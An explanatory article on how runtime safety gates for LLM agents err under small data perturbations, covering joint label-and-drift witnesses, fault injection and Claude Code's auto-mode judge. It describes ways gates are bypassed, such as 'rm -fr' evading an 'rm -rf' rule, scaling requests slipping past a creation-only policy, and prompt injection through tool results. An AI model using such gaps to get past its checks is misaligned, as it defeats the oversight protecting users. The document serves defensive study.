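# How often runtime safety gates for autonomous agents allow unsafe actions under small perturbations

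## What a runtime gate decides and which errors it can make

A runtime gate checks each action that an autonomous agent proposes before it is carried out, and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The agent is software in which a large language model chooses each step and ordinary code carries it out, for example by sending an email, moving money, editing a file or reconfiguring a server. The gate is meant to enforce a policy, a rule that defines which actions are safe in which states. A shop might limit each customer to $1,000 in refunds per day and use a gate to enforce that limit on its refund agent.

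One way to measure how often a gate makes wrong decisions is to run it over a log of past cases and count the errors. But a gate can be right on nearly every recorded case and still allow actions that become unsafe when the data behind the decision is slightly wrong, a few minutes old or differently worded. The frequency of those errors has to be measured separately, which requires specifying exactly what the gate decides, when, and from what information.

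### The agent loop and the places for a gate

A tool-using agent works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as "process a refund, amount 400". The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then writes another call, and the loop continues until the task ends. Because the model uses each result to write the next call, an error in a result can lead to a wrong action one step later.

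A gate can run just before a call executes, or after a tool returns data and before the agent acts on it. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, lets developers add hooks at both points, which are small programs that the harness runs at fixed moments. According to Anthropic's documentation, one hook runs after the model writes a call's parameters and before the harness processes the call, and another runs immediately after a tool completes.

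The two placements differ mainly in what information the gate has. Suppose the refund agent first looks up a customer's account and then proposes a refund. A gate on the lookup decides whether the agent may read the account before the account's contents are available. A gate that takes both the returned record and the proposed refund as input has more information, and it still acts before any money moves. Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) observe in *CAGE*, a paper on the later kind of gate, that almost all deployed permission systems are of the earlier kind, which decides whether a call may run but not whether the agent may safely act on what the call returns.

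A gate can check only the actions that pass through it, wherever it is placed. Delattre and colleagues found that the policy deployed on a live server cluster covered requests to create a workload but not requests to scale one, so the unsafe change went through as a scaling request. An error count taken at the gate would not include this case.

### Written rules, trained classifiers and language-model judges

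The simplest gate is a written rule in a policy engine, a program that evaluates such rules. In the Amazon Web Services (AWS) tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a rule permits a refund when the amount in the call is below $1,000. In the tutorial's test, the engine permits a refund of $500 and denies one of $2,000. The engine runs outside the agent's own code, intercepts every call, and denies any that no rule explicitly permits. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that can also depend on earlier events in the session, such as an approval before a transfer or a running total under a budget, and on a score from a separate detector.

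A written rule always produces the same result for the same input, which makes it easy to audit, but it can fail to capture what its writer meant. For example, a script in Anthropic's documentation denies any shell command containing "rm -rf", which deletes a directory and everything in it. The command "rm -fr" does the same thing but doesn't match the rule.

Sometimes no one can write the rule down. For example, a bank may have years of transactions labelled fraudulent or honest but no formula that separates them. It can train a classifier on these records to score each new record and proposed action, and the gate allows the action if the score falls on the safe side of a threshold. Such a gate has an extra source of error, because the classifier only approximates the policy behind the labels. Gate–policy fidelity is how closely the classifier matches that policy.

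Other policies depend on meaning. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of runtime gates, gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can check exactly whether the day's transfers to one recipient exceed a cap, but deciding whether an email contains personal information requires a judge that will sometimes be wrong.

The best-documented judge of this sort in wide use is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model handles approvals that the user would otherwise give by hand. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules first allow actions that can do little damage, such as reading files and editing files inside the project. The model judges the rest against more than twenty default block rules written in prose, and against what the user asked for. A quick yes-or-no pass leans towards blocking,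 and a slower pass with explicit reasoning then re-examines only the actions that the quick pass flagged. The model has to infer some of the user's intent to recognize, for instance, that a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorize the agent to delete branches on the shared server.

### False allows, false blocks and the cost of each

Set against the policy, the gate's decisions have these outcomes:

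| Gate's decision | Policy counts the action as safe | Policy counts the action as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The agent proceeds | False allow |
| Block | False block | The gate stops the harm |
| Refer | A person spends time on a safe action | A person has a chance to stop the harm |

Some authors list more decisions. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026), for example, includes delaying an action and reshaping it. For measuring errors, the most important distinction is between allowing an action and every other decision. A gate abstains when, instead of allowing an action itself, it blocks the action or sends it to a person.

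According to Anthropic, a mistaken block in auto mode typically sets the agent back by only one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and turns to the user.

A false allow can be impossible to undo. Once the refund has left the account, no later check can bring it back, and the shop has to ask the customer for the money. Ray makes this precise with the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A monitor that could hold each payment until its confirmation arrived would enforce that policy perfectly. A gate that has to decide immediately may allow a payment that is never confirmed, and it can only rule this out by also blocking payments that would have been confirmed. Koch treats reversibility as one test of whether a control belongs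 at runtime. If people can correct an action afterwards, the check can wait for an audit, but an action that is hard to undo needs the check first. In his example, a purchasing agent's orders above €5,000 always go to a person.

Suppose that wrongly allowing a $400 refund loses the full amount and needlessly blocking it costs $2 in delay. If the refund is unsafe with probability *p*, allowing it costs 400*p* dollars on average and blocking it costs 2(1 − *p*). Allowing it is cheaper only when *p* is below 2/402, or about 0.5%, so a gate should block the refund even if it is 99% likely to be safe. For a draft email that the user can delete, the two errors are much closer in harm, so a gate can allow it at a much higher *p*.

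Judging gates only by their false allows would favour one that allows nothing, which is useless. So a false-allow figure means little without the autonomy share, the share of all proposed actions that the gate lets the agent carry out without human review. Delattre and colleagues report that their strictest rule-based gate cleared 56.8% of decisions on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of payment transactions, and left 43.2% for human review.

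Whether that 43.2% is safe depends on the people who review it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, but Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many users approve prompts without looking. A gate that refers too many actions can therefore make its reviewers less careful.

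### Why some decisions need the returned data

The $1,000 rule in the AWS tutorial checks a number that is already in the call, so a gate can apply it without looking anything up. The shop's policy instead caps the total refunds a customer receives in a day. Suppose the agent proposes a $400 refund. The action is safe if the account record shows $300 in refunds so far that day, for a new total of $700, but unsafe if it shows $700, for a new total of $1,100. The call is the same in both cases, and the tutorial's rule would permit it. A running total kept within the session would catch the unsafe case only if the earlier refunds happened in that session. If a colleague issued them by telephone, the gate has to check the account record.

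Delattre and colleagues state in a proposition that a gate cannot always be right if it does not receive a tool result that determines whether an action is safe. Suppose the policy counts an action as safe under one tool result and unsafe under another. The gate has the same input in both cases, so a deterministic gate must give the same answer, which is either a false block in the first case or a false allow in the second. A gate that instead allows the action with probability *q* is wrong with probability 1 − *q* in the first case and *q* in the second, so its two error probabilities always add up to one. Training cannot fix this because the missing fact is not in the input.

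The number of errors a gate makes without the account record depends on how often identical proposals differ in safety. Suppose that out of 100 proposals to refund $400, the account record makes 66 safe and 34 unsafe. Without the record, the gate makes the fewest errors by allowing all 100, including the 34 unsafe refunds.

Tool results can expose a gate to attack, because web pages, files and emails can carry planted instructions that a language model may follow if it reads them. For that reason Anthropic withholds tool results from the auto mode judge, which sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A separate detector screens tool results before the agent reads them. Anthropic acknowledges that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent got the job's identifier from a real query or made it up. But when Anthropic tried adding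 the agent's own messages and the tool results, the judge did worse on a test set of overeager actions.

That finding may look odd next to a theorem in Ray, which says that for a fixed decision extra information never worsens the best achievable trade-off between false blocks and false allows. The theorem concerns the best possible rule, which can simply ignore what it does not need. A real language model reading a long transcript has no such guarantee. (Anthropic also added the two kinds of text together, so its result doesn't show how much harm the tool results did by themselves.)

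A middle course is to give the gate selected facts without the free text. The gate that Delattre and colleagues propose receives only a typed record, meaning named fields with values of a fixed kind, such as a source label and a risk score. Auto mode has since moved partly in this direction. By August 2026, Anthropic had begun to give the judge the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work. It had also begun to check whether the destination of a code upload is public or private, since the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes.

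To see how much the returned record matters, Delattre and colleagues generated 10,000 matched pairs of cases in each of three domains, which were finance, the monitoring of online services, and security operations. The two cases in a pair shared the proposed action and the format of the returned record. An oracle, the source of true labels in a test, used a formula that evaluates the policy directly to mark each case safe or unsafe. The label changed with the return in 42.5–45.6% of pairs. Always giving the more common label was wrong in 31.6–34.0% of cases. These two results are consistent, because if the rarer label covers a third of cases and the two returns in a pair are independent draws, the labels differ in 2 × ⅓ × ⅔, or 44%, of pairs.

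A learned gate erred 28–33% of the time without access to the call's return value, little better than always giving the same answer, and 0.4–0.7% of the time with access. The records came from a synthetic generator, so these percentages don't describe any company's traffic. A business whose rules mostly test the call's arguments would have far fewer such pairs. The large drop is still hard to dismiss, because the proposition predicts it wherever the policy depends on the return value.

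An error rate of 0.4–0.7% means that the gate was right more than 99% of the time, but the oracle labelled the same record that the gate received, so the test could not detect small errors in the record itself. In the $400 refund example, the lookup might return $550 from a copy made a few minutes ago. The total would be $950, so the gate would allow the refund, and a test on observed records would score the decision as correct. If another $100 had gone out in those few minutes, the customer would actually have received $1,050, which is over the limit. The error rate doesn't show how many of the gate's correct decisions lie that close to a limit, or what share of the actions it allows would be unsafe if the record were wrong by a plausible amount.

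## Why a gate that is right on observed cases allows unsafe actions nearby

### Distance to the unsafe boundary

The refund that brings a customer's recorded total to $950 is $50 below the shop's limit. That $50 is the decision's boundary distance, the smallest change in the data that would make the action unsafe. The decision can become a false allow only if the record is off by more than $50.

A gate's accuracy depends only on which side of the limit each case falls. Suppose two shops have gates that both score 100% when applying the $1,000 rule to their recorded data. In the first shop, the refunds the gate allows bring customers' totals to less than $400. In the second, they bring the totals to between $920 and $1,000, perhaps because staff split large refunds to fit under the limit. If the account records can lag by up to $100, the first gate still can't make a false allow, but every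 refund the second gate allows could be one.

Most records contain labels as well as numbers, and either can be wrong. The perturbation budget is the declared set of deviations that a test or gate covers. Delattre and colleagues define theirs as at most *d* wrong labels together with a numerical drift of at most *ε*, after putting all the numbers on a common scale. In their main setting, *d* is 1 and *ε* is 0.10, values they chose by injecting faults into the software that assembles the records. The boundary distance is the smallest change in the numbers that would make the action unsafe under at least one set of labels that the budget permits.

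A case is robust-safe if it is safe everywhere within the perturbation budget. A witness is a case that is safe as observed but unsafe somewhere within that budget. A point gate judges only the observed record, so it treats the two alike. A neighborhood gate allows an action only if it is safe for every record within the budget, so it refuses witnesses.

### High accuracy with many nearby errors

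In tests by Delattre and colleagues, a learned gate was right on essentially all observed cases, both for familiar tools and for a tool left out of its training. When an attacker searched the budget for failures, the gate's false-allow rate was 1.7% for the familiar tools and 9.2% for the new one. When the policy's limits differed from those in training, accuracy fell only to 95%, but the false-allow rate under attack rose to 47.5%.

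A gate that is more accurate on observed records can have a higher false-allow rate under perturbation. On a sample with many cases near the limit, the exact rule was right on every observed record but had a false-allow rate of 30% within the perturbation budget. A neural network that was right on about 91% of the same kind of records had a rate of 23%. Some of the network's mistakes were probably refusals of safe cases close to the limit, which lower its accuracy on observed data but help it avoid false allows when the data may be wrong.

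The exact rule fails because the true answer changes with the record. A learned gate can also fail when the true answer stays the same, because a small change in the input can move a case across the classifier's own decision boundary. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto et al., 2025) tested nine classifiers on a dataset of legitimate and phishing web addresses. On unaltered records, the classifiers recognized 92.5–97.4% of the cases in the class of interest. After an attack that altered each record within a fixed distance while keeping it valid, they recognized 8.3–56.9%. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, had the best score on unaltered records but fell from 97.4% to 16.3%. A neural network called STG fell from 93.3% to 56.9%.

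Those attacks searched for the worst change and assumed full knowledge of the model. Attacks with narrower limits on what can change give milder results. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) reports attacks on models that predict loan defaults, restricted to the fields that could plausibly change. For logistic regression, AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays, fell moderately, from 0.904 to 0.862. But the number of predicted defaults dropped from about 17,230 to 15,950, so a lender that approved every applicant not predicted to default would have approved about 1,300 more.

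Even changes that leave a record's content intact can alter decisions. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) gave seven language models the same rows of data in different formats and column orders. Between 32% and 43% of each model's classifications changed under at least one of these changes. Overall performance moved much less, by under a point for some models and up to seven for others. The changed decisions were mostly borderline ones that were right about as often as wrong, so new errors and new correct answers largely cancelled out. In a gate they would not cancel in the same way, because a false allow can do far more harm than a false block.

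### A wrong source label and a small drift

Delattre and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that approves transactions. The policy allows approval up to a risk score of 0.60 if the score comes from a credit check, or up to 0.52 if it comes from a sanctions screen, which looks for people and companies under legal restrictions. The gate receives a record with a credit check as the source and a score of 0.46.

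Two things may be wrong with this record. The source label may be out of date, so that the score really came from the sanctions screen. The score itself may also have drifted by up to 0.10 since the tool produced it. The possibilities are:

| True source | True score | Limit | Approval is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit check (as observed) | 0.46 | 0.60 | Safe |
| Credit check | 0.56 | 0.60 | Safe |
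| Sanctions screen | 0.46 | 0.52 | Safe |
| Sanctions screen | 0.56 | 0.52 | Unsafe |

A cautious developer might add two checks to the gate, one that raises the score by 0.10 and keeps the label, and one that changes the label and keeps the score. The record passes both checks because it fails only when the label and the score are wrong together, and neither check changes both.

The observed score is 0.14 below the credit-check limit but only 0.06 below the sanctions limit. Because the budget allows a wrong label, the boundary distance is the smaller gap, 0.06, so a drift of 0.10 is enough to cross the boundary.

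This case is a joint witness, meaning that it passes every check that varies one kind of field alone, but some combination of changes within the budget makes it unsafe. The same can happen outside finance. Delattre and colleagues describe an infrastructure agent whose record mixes up the staging environment, where developers try out changes, and the production environment, which customers use. The record's cost and risk figures may be nearly right but still too high for production.

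### Why separate checks do not combine

Delattre and colleagues prove that this gap exists in general. For some policies and records, every permitted drift in the number is safe under the observed label, and every permitted label is safe at the observed number, but some permitted combination of label and drift is unsafe. So a certificate, a proof that a decision holds for every change within a budget, cannot be assembled from separate proofs about labels and numbers.

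The proof needs only one number *x* and two labels. Let the action be safe when *x* ≤ *q* under the observed label, and when *x* ≤ *q* − *Δ* under the other label, where *Δ* is greater than zero. The number may drift by up to *ε*, also greater than zero. The action then passes both separate checks and fails the combined one when three conditions hold:

- It stays safe under drift alone, so *x* + *ε* ≤ *q*, which means *x* ≤ *q* − *ε*.
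- It stays safe under the other label alone, so *x* ≤ *q* − *Δ*.
- It becomes unsafe under both, so *x* + *ε* > *q* − *Δ*, which means *x* > *q* − *Δ* − *ε*.

Together these conditions require *x* to lie in the interval (*q* − *Δ* − *ε*, min(*q* − *ε*, *q* − *Δ*)]. The interval has length *Δ* if its upper end is *q* − *ε* and length *ε* if its upper end is *q* − *Δ*, so its length is min(*Δ*, *ε*). This is greater than zero, so some *x* always satisfies all three conditions, which proves the theorem.

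For the credit check, *q* is 0.60, *Δ* is 0.08 and *ε* is 0.10. The joint witnesses fill (0.42, 0.50], and the observed score of 0.46 lies in the middle. The full range of scores for a record labelled "credit check" looks like this:

| Observed score | Wrong label alone | Drift alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.42 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Above 0.42, up to 0.50 | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
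| Above 0.50, up to 0.52 | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.52, up to 0.60 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

A point gate approves every score up to 0.60. Adding the two separate checks lowers this limit to 0.50, which removes more than half of the range that contains witnesses. Lowering the limit to 0.42 requires checking the combination.

Joint witnesses of this kind occur only when the limit depends on the label and the record carries the more lenient label. If both sources had the same limit, *Δ* would be zero and a check for drift alone would be enough. If the recorded label had been "sanctions screen", a label error could only have relaxed the limit, and the drift check would have caught every dangerous case. In the example, the gate can catch these joint cases by comparing the drifted score with the strictest limit among the plausible labels. A later section describes the methods needed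 for policies with many fields and several limits.

The formula also held in a test on real policy software. Delattre and colleagues set two limits on a workload's normalized cost, 0.80 for a lenient service tier and 0.50 for a strict one, and permitted a drift of 0.10. Because the drift is smaller than the gap between the limits, the joint witnesses should span 0.10, from 0.40 to 0.50. Kyverno, a policy engine for server clusters, behaved as predicted in all 18 checks. For six joint witnesses in that range, it admitted the workload as observed, with only the tier changed, and with only the cost raised, but rejected it with both changes.

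Software testers have long dealt with failures of this form. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a fault that appears only when "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2". According to NIST, one or two parameters cause most software failures, and progressively fewer involve three or more. Testing each field separately would miss every failure that depends on two fields together, so a gate whose limit depends on two labels would need a test that changes both.

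Research on certified classifiers supports the same conclusion. By its own account, *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) was the first study to certify decisions against joint changes to category labels and numbers, using census and credit data. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) shows that the guarantee shrinks quickly when labels may also be wrong. On census data, its method could certify some decisions against numerical changes of up to 1.9 on a standardized scale when all labels were correct, but none beyond 0.75 when up to two labels could be wrong.

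### How different gates handle witnesses

Delattre and colleagues compared gates on 10,000 records based on the IEEE-CIS card transactions, using a policy they wrote in which the limit on a risk score depends on the score's source. Of these records, 6,032 were witnesses for a budget of one wrong label and a drift of 0.10, including both joint witnesses and cases that a single-field check would catch. This share is far higher than the frequency of joint witnesses in ordinary traffic, so the comparison shows how gates handle witnesses but not how often witnesses occur in practice.

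| Gate | What it evaluates | Witnesses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | The observed record | 100% |
| Learned point gate | The observed record | 99.3% |
| Language-model judge (32 billion parameters) | The observed record | 92% |
| The same judge, told the budget | The worst case, as far as the judge can find it | 44 ± 43% |
| Learned neighborhood gate | The whole budget | 1.5 ± 0.4% |
| Exact neighborhood gate | The whole budget | 0% |

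Several of these figures follow from the definitions. Every witness is safe as observed, so a rule that evaluates the observed record correctly must allow all of them. The learned point gate approximates that rule, and the 0.7% of witnesses it refused are approximation errors. The 0% in the bottom row also follows from the definitions, because an exact neighborhood gate refuses any case with an unsafe record inside the budget, and every witness has one. These rows confirm that the software works and show the size of the difference, but they are not experimental findings.

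The learned neighborhood gate's certificate covers its classifier's decision, but the classifier does not match the policy everywhere. As a result, 8.2% of the actions the gate certified in this run were unsafe somewhere within the perturbation budget.

The 32-billion-parameter judge allowed 92% of witnesses when it saw only the record. When the prompt stated the exact budget and asked about the worst case, it allowed 44% on average, but the share ranged from none to all across three harmless paraphrases of the same instruction. A newer model with 36 billion parameters allowed 26% without the budget and 14% on average with it. With sampling randomness switched off, it allowed 62% under one wording and none under the other two, so the paraphrase must have caused the difference.

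Interpreting the 26% also requires knowing how many robust-safe cases the same judge refused, which the comparison doesn't report. A related test suggests that joint witnesses are hard to distinguish from robust-safe cases using the observed record. A classifier that read the full transcript and was right on every observed case separated the two with an AUC of only 0.54–0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

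Both judges were fairly small open-weight models, and the newer one ran without step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model might well compare 0.56 with 0.52 correctly if instructed to. Delattre and colleagues concede that a judge able to check every combination would support their argument, because it would be acting as a neighborhood gate. However capable a judge is, it cannot determine which deviations are plausible from the observed record alone unless someone supplies the budget.

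### Tests in which the action took effect

In a real system, something after the gate might still stop an unsafe action. Delattre and colleagues therefore tested complete agent systems, in which allowed actions took effect. The agents could approve payments in a finance simulation or suppress alerts in a server monitoring simulation. On joint witnesses, with no gate, the unsafe action went through in 100% of finance episodes and 40% of monitoring episodes. The rates were the same with a learned point gate and with a gate that combined separate certificates for labels and numbers. With a gate that decided before the record came back, the rates fell to 44% for finance and 23% for monitoring, presumably because it refused more actions of every kind.

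The joint certificate allowed no unsafe actions in 300 episodes, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.3% on the failure rate. On clean traffic, the gate still allowed privileged actions at rates of 23% in finance and 12% in monitoring, all of them safe, so it was not simply blocking everything.

The researchers also ran a test on a live server cluster, where a registry listed the service tier that determined how large a workload could be. When they made the registry return an outdated, lenient tier, the cluster's policy engine admitted a workload that was too large for its true tier. The engine rejected the same workload when the registry was current. The certified gate blocked the workload in both cases and let a safe one through. In a related test, four language models each submitted the unsafe change through a working tool connection. All four changes took effect without the gate,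 and none did with it.

The clearest case used Marble, an open-source engine that makes fraud and money-laundering decisions. The researchers gave it a rule whose risk limit depended on the source of the score, then sent it 100 joint witnesses built from real card transactions, each with an outdated, lenient source label. Marble approved and stored all 100. When the certified gate was placed in front of Marble, it blocked all 100 and still let robust-safe transactions through. The researchers also submitted the true worst-case data for 40 of the cases, and Marble sent all 40 to review. Its rule was correct, but it had approved the transactions because the data it received was wrong.

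The researchers got 100 out of 100 by selecting joint witnesses and making the harmful deviation happen every time, so the figure is not a failure rate for fraud engines. In ordinary use, a decision would go wrong in this way only if it was a joint witness and the harmful deviation also occurred. If 5% of decisions were joint witnesses and the harmful combination of errors independently affected one record in 1,000, that would happen in about one decision in 20,000.

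An attacker can change that calculation by choosing which cases to submit. In one experiment, Delattre and colleagues selected card transactions closer to the limit, and the share that an exact neighborhood gate refused rose from 41% to 99%. None of the transactions it allowed was unsafe anywhere within the perturbation budget. A point gate would still have allowed every transaction in that selection that looked safe as observed.

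### How common joint witnesses are

The theorem gives the width of the interval that holds joint witnesses. How many cases fall inside depends on how the numbers are distributed. Delattre and colleagues varied the gap between the two limits while keeping the permitted drift at 0.10, and counted joint witnesses among card transactions and among processor-load readings from Amazon's cloud servers:

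| Gap between the limits | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card transactions | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Server readings | 0.2% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

The frequency rises in both datasets until the gap exceeds the drift and then stays level, as min(*Δ*, *ε*) predicts. But at a gap of 0.08, the servers have more than three times as many joint witnesses as the card transactions. A developer who knows the limits and the drift can therefore calculate where joint witnesses lie, but needs the system's own records to count them.

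Across their settings, Delattre and colleagues report a natural frequency of 3.5–12% for joint witnesses. The 3.5% figure comes from a smaller drift of 0.03, and the same setting gives 8.9% at a drift of 0.10. For the card transactions, they report 6.4% in one analysis and 3.3% in others with the same gap and drift, and they do not explain the difference. The range is best read as a sign that joint witnesses can make up several percent of decisions under policies of this kind.

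Most of those policies were written for the experiments. The main exception comes from OpenFisca, a project that turns legislation into code. In its French model, the income ceilings for a housing scheme differ between zones by €5,029 to €34,543, depending on the zones and household size. Delattre and colleagues applied this rule unchanged to 20,000 generated cases. A point gate granted all 1,773 joint witnesses, while an exact neighborhood gate granted none. However, the applicants' records were synthetic, and the zone describes the housing's location rather than the tool that produced the record.

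The paper also looked for real systems in which the limit depends on the source of the data, as it does in the credit-check example. About 1,424 policies for server clusters and cloud services contained 39 numerical limits, none of which varied with the source. In public registries of agent tools, 31 of the 622 tools with typed results looked like candidates, but none had a documented limit of this kind. Collections of published business rules did contain limits that change with a label, in 4.9–11.5% of cases, but the label always described the subject of the decision, such as a person's status or region.

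From this evidence, Delattre and colleagues claim that joint witnesses exist and that running systems can act on them. They state that the prevalence of joint witnesses in deployed agents is unmeasured. Public registries and sample rules may be a poor guide to the private policies of banks and hospitals, where limits that depend on the source seem more likely. Labels that describe a customer or region can also be out of date. The same arithmetic then applies as for a wrong source, although these errors may be rarer.

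The missing field data matter less for witnesses that involve only one field. These require only a numerical limit and a value that may be slightly wrong, as with the $950 refund. The limit does not have to depend on a label.

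## Choosing the perturbations and measuring their size

The refund that brings a customer's recorded total to $950 is a witness if the account record can be wrong by $60, but it is robust-safe if the record can be wrong by at most $40. The same gate, tested on the same cases, can therefore have very different false-allow rates under two perturbation budgets. Anyone who declares a budget has to decide which kinds of deviation it covers and then measure how large they get in the system the gate protects.

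### Record errors, rewordings and late changes

In a record error, the record is already wrong when the gate reads it, as when the shop's lookup misses a recent $100 refund. In a rewording, the facts and the proposed action stay the same, but the text a judge reads changes, as when "the kettle arrived cracked" becomes "cracked kettle on arrival". In a late change, the record is right when the gate reads it, but the world changes before the action executes. For example, a colleague might issue another $100 refund while the agent's refund is waiting.

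Each needs its own test, because the correct label comes from a different place:

| Perturbation | What the tester changes | What determines the correct label | What counts as a false allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record error | The true state behind the record | The true state | The gate allows an action that is unsafe in the true state |
| Rewording | The text that the judge reads | The original facts, so the label stays the same | The gate allows an unsafe action under the new wording |
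| Late change | The state after the gate's check | The state at execution | The action takes effect when it is no longer safe |

A tester who applies the wrong label rule can get a meaningless result. If the true state changes but the tester keeps the label of the observed record, every witness that the gate allows counts as a correct decision. With rewordings, the tester has to check that the facts stay the same. Replacing "staging" with "the live environment" changes the facts, so it is a record error.

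Different perturbations also need different starting cases. Record errors and late changes can make a safe-looking action unsafe, so tests of these should include many actions that are safe according to the observed state. Rewording can't make a safe action unsafe, so it can produce false allows only when the action was already unsafe. Rewording safe actions shows only whether the gate blocks them inconsistently. A later section covers how much rewording affects language-model judges.

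In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied web pages that change between the moment a browser agent captures the page and the moment its action reaches it. This window can last several seconds because the model has to choose an action, and the page keeps running in the meantime. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement can load over the spot the agent is about to click. On a shopping page, the price can change while the purchase button stays the same. The agent makes the same click whether or not the page has changed, so a tester has to label the click by its effect when it reaches the page.

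The researchers' countermeasure checks the page for relevant changes just before the action and aborts if it finds any. This shortens the window to around a tenth of a second but doesn't close it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) report that three countermeasures together reduced vulnerabilities of this type in executed runs from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 agent tasks.

A second check can catch a late change, but it doesn't help with a record error if both checks read the same outdated copy, so the gate needs a budget for record errors.

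Some benchmarks use "perturbation" for tests of the agent instead of the gate. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 525 perturbation cases by planting instructions in the data that agents read, making users' goals ambiguous, or causing tool errors, and graded how well the whole agent system handled them. Those grades don't separate the gate's decisions from the agent's behavior, so we can't derive a gate's false-allow rate from them.

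### Measuring record errors by fault injection

Software that assembles a record from several sources can go wrong in a limited number of ways. In fault injection, a tester causes these faults on purpose and measures what they do to the record. Delattre and colleagues did this 4,000 times for each fault. They recorded how many labels changed and how far the numbers moved. The main faults were:

- **Stale source label:** the record names a tool that did not produce the score.
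- **Wrong policy pack:** the record points to the rules for a different setting.
- **Read-then-act race:** a label such as "staging" becomes wrong between the read and the action.
- **Outdated cache:** the numbers come from an earlier copy.
- **Swapped fields:** two values end up in each other's place.
- **Key collision:** two records share a lookup key, so the cache returns the wrong one.

They also injected small random changes in the numbers and mismatches in how the software scales them. The table below shows the results for a budget of one wrong label and a drift of 0.10. The last column gives the false-allow rates of an exact neighborhood gate in finance and in server monitoring.

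| Fault | Labels changed | Faulty records within the budget | False allows (finance / monitoring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale source label | 1 | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Wrong policy pack or read-then-act race | 1 | 100% | Not listed separately |
| Small random changes | 0 | 99.8% | Not listed separately |
| Scaling mismatch | 0 | 97.4% | Not listed separately |
| Outdated cache | 0 | About 64% | 1.4% / 1.8% |
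| Swapped fields | 0 | About 13–18% | 8.9% / 2.8% |
| Key collision | 0 | About 0–1% | 32.5% / 24.4% |

An escape is a real deviation that falls outside the declared budget. Because this gate makes no errors inside the budget, all its false allows come from escapes. But most escapes don't cause a false allow. About 36% of the outdated-cache records fell outside the budget, yet the false-allow rate was under 2%, presumably because many of the actions were far from a limit or the numbers moved in a safe direction. The escape rate among allowed actions is therefore an upper bound on the gate's total false-allow rate, and often a loose one.

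Delattre and colleagues based the radius on the drift that remained after checks on the record's integrity and age. The 95th percentile of this drift was 0.079–0.095, just inside the declared radius of 0.10. Drift from swapped fields and key collisions remained outside the radius. For key collisions, the 95th percentile was about 1.2, or 12 times the radius. A radius of 1.2 would exceed the full range of a score that runs from 0 to 1, so the gate would allow almost nothing. The researchers leave these faults to other checks, which confirm that each field holds the right kind of value and that the record belongs to the right customer or server.

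They then tested whether the permitted label changes were overfitted to the injected faults. They left out one fault at a time, rebuilt the set of permitted changes, and measured how often the omitted fault escaped. Stale source labels, wrong policy packs and races never escaped, presumably because the rebuilt set still included the same label changes. Swapped fields escaped in 81–87% of cases and key collisions in at least 98%. This check is useful, but it covers only the faults they thought to inject.

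Permitting every conceivable label change would be safer, but the gate would block more safe actions. In one test, a certified gate allowed 17.2% of robust-safe cases. Adding one unnecessary label alternative to the budget reduced that share to 10.9%, and adding eight reduced it to 0.2%.

The number of labels that may be wrong at once is also a choice. Delattre and colleagues permit one wrong label because they assume faults occur one at a time. When they let an adversary change two labels, the exact gate built for one had false-allow rates of 12.6% in finance and 29.7% in monitoring. They recommend permitting two wrong labels if an attacker might cause faults. In a finance test with a learned gate, permitting two wrong labels lowered the share of robust-safe cases that the gate allowed from 58.7% to 50.7%.

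### What a 95th percentile leaves uncovered

If the 95th percentile of drift is 0.095, 95% of the measured deviations were no larger than 0.095, but the other 5% could be larger by any amount. When Delattre and colleagues let an adversary move the numbers by up to 0.11, the gate built for 0.10 had false-allow rates of 4.6% in finance and 8.3% in monitoring. When the adversary could move them by up to 0.50, almost every action the gate allowed could be made unsafe.

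Those are worst-case rates, because the adversary chooses the most harmful deviation for each action. In another experiment, the researchers set the budget to cover 95% of injected faults and then applied a fresh sample of the same faults. The false-allow rate was about 3.8%, and every false allow came from faults the budget did not cover.

Neither figure gives the rate in ordinary use, because the percentile describes only faulty records and most records may be correct. If faults affect one record in 100 and 5% of them escape, one decision in 2,000 involves an escape. But if every record is slightly out of date, the 5% rate applies to every decision.

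The percentile also depends on the mix of faults. If a sample contains 96 rounding errors for every four key collisions, its 95th percentile of drift is tiny, and every collision exceeds it. Injecting each fault equally often is a reasonable way to learn what each one does, but it doesn't reproduce how often each occurs in practice. A developer should report drift separately for each fault and estimate how common each one is from incident logs or audits.

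### One radius for different kinds of fields

Delattre and colleagues put the quantities on a common scale, so a radius of 0.10 has no unit. They scale bounded quantities, such as processor load, to run from 0 to 1. They take logarithms of amounts of money and response times before scaling them, because these can occasionally be very large.

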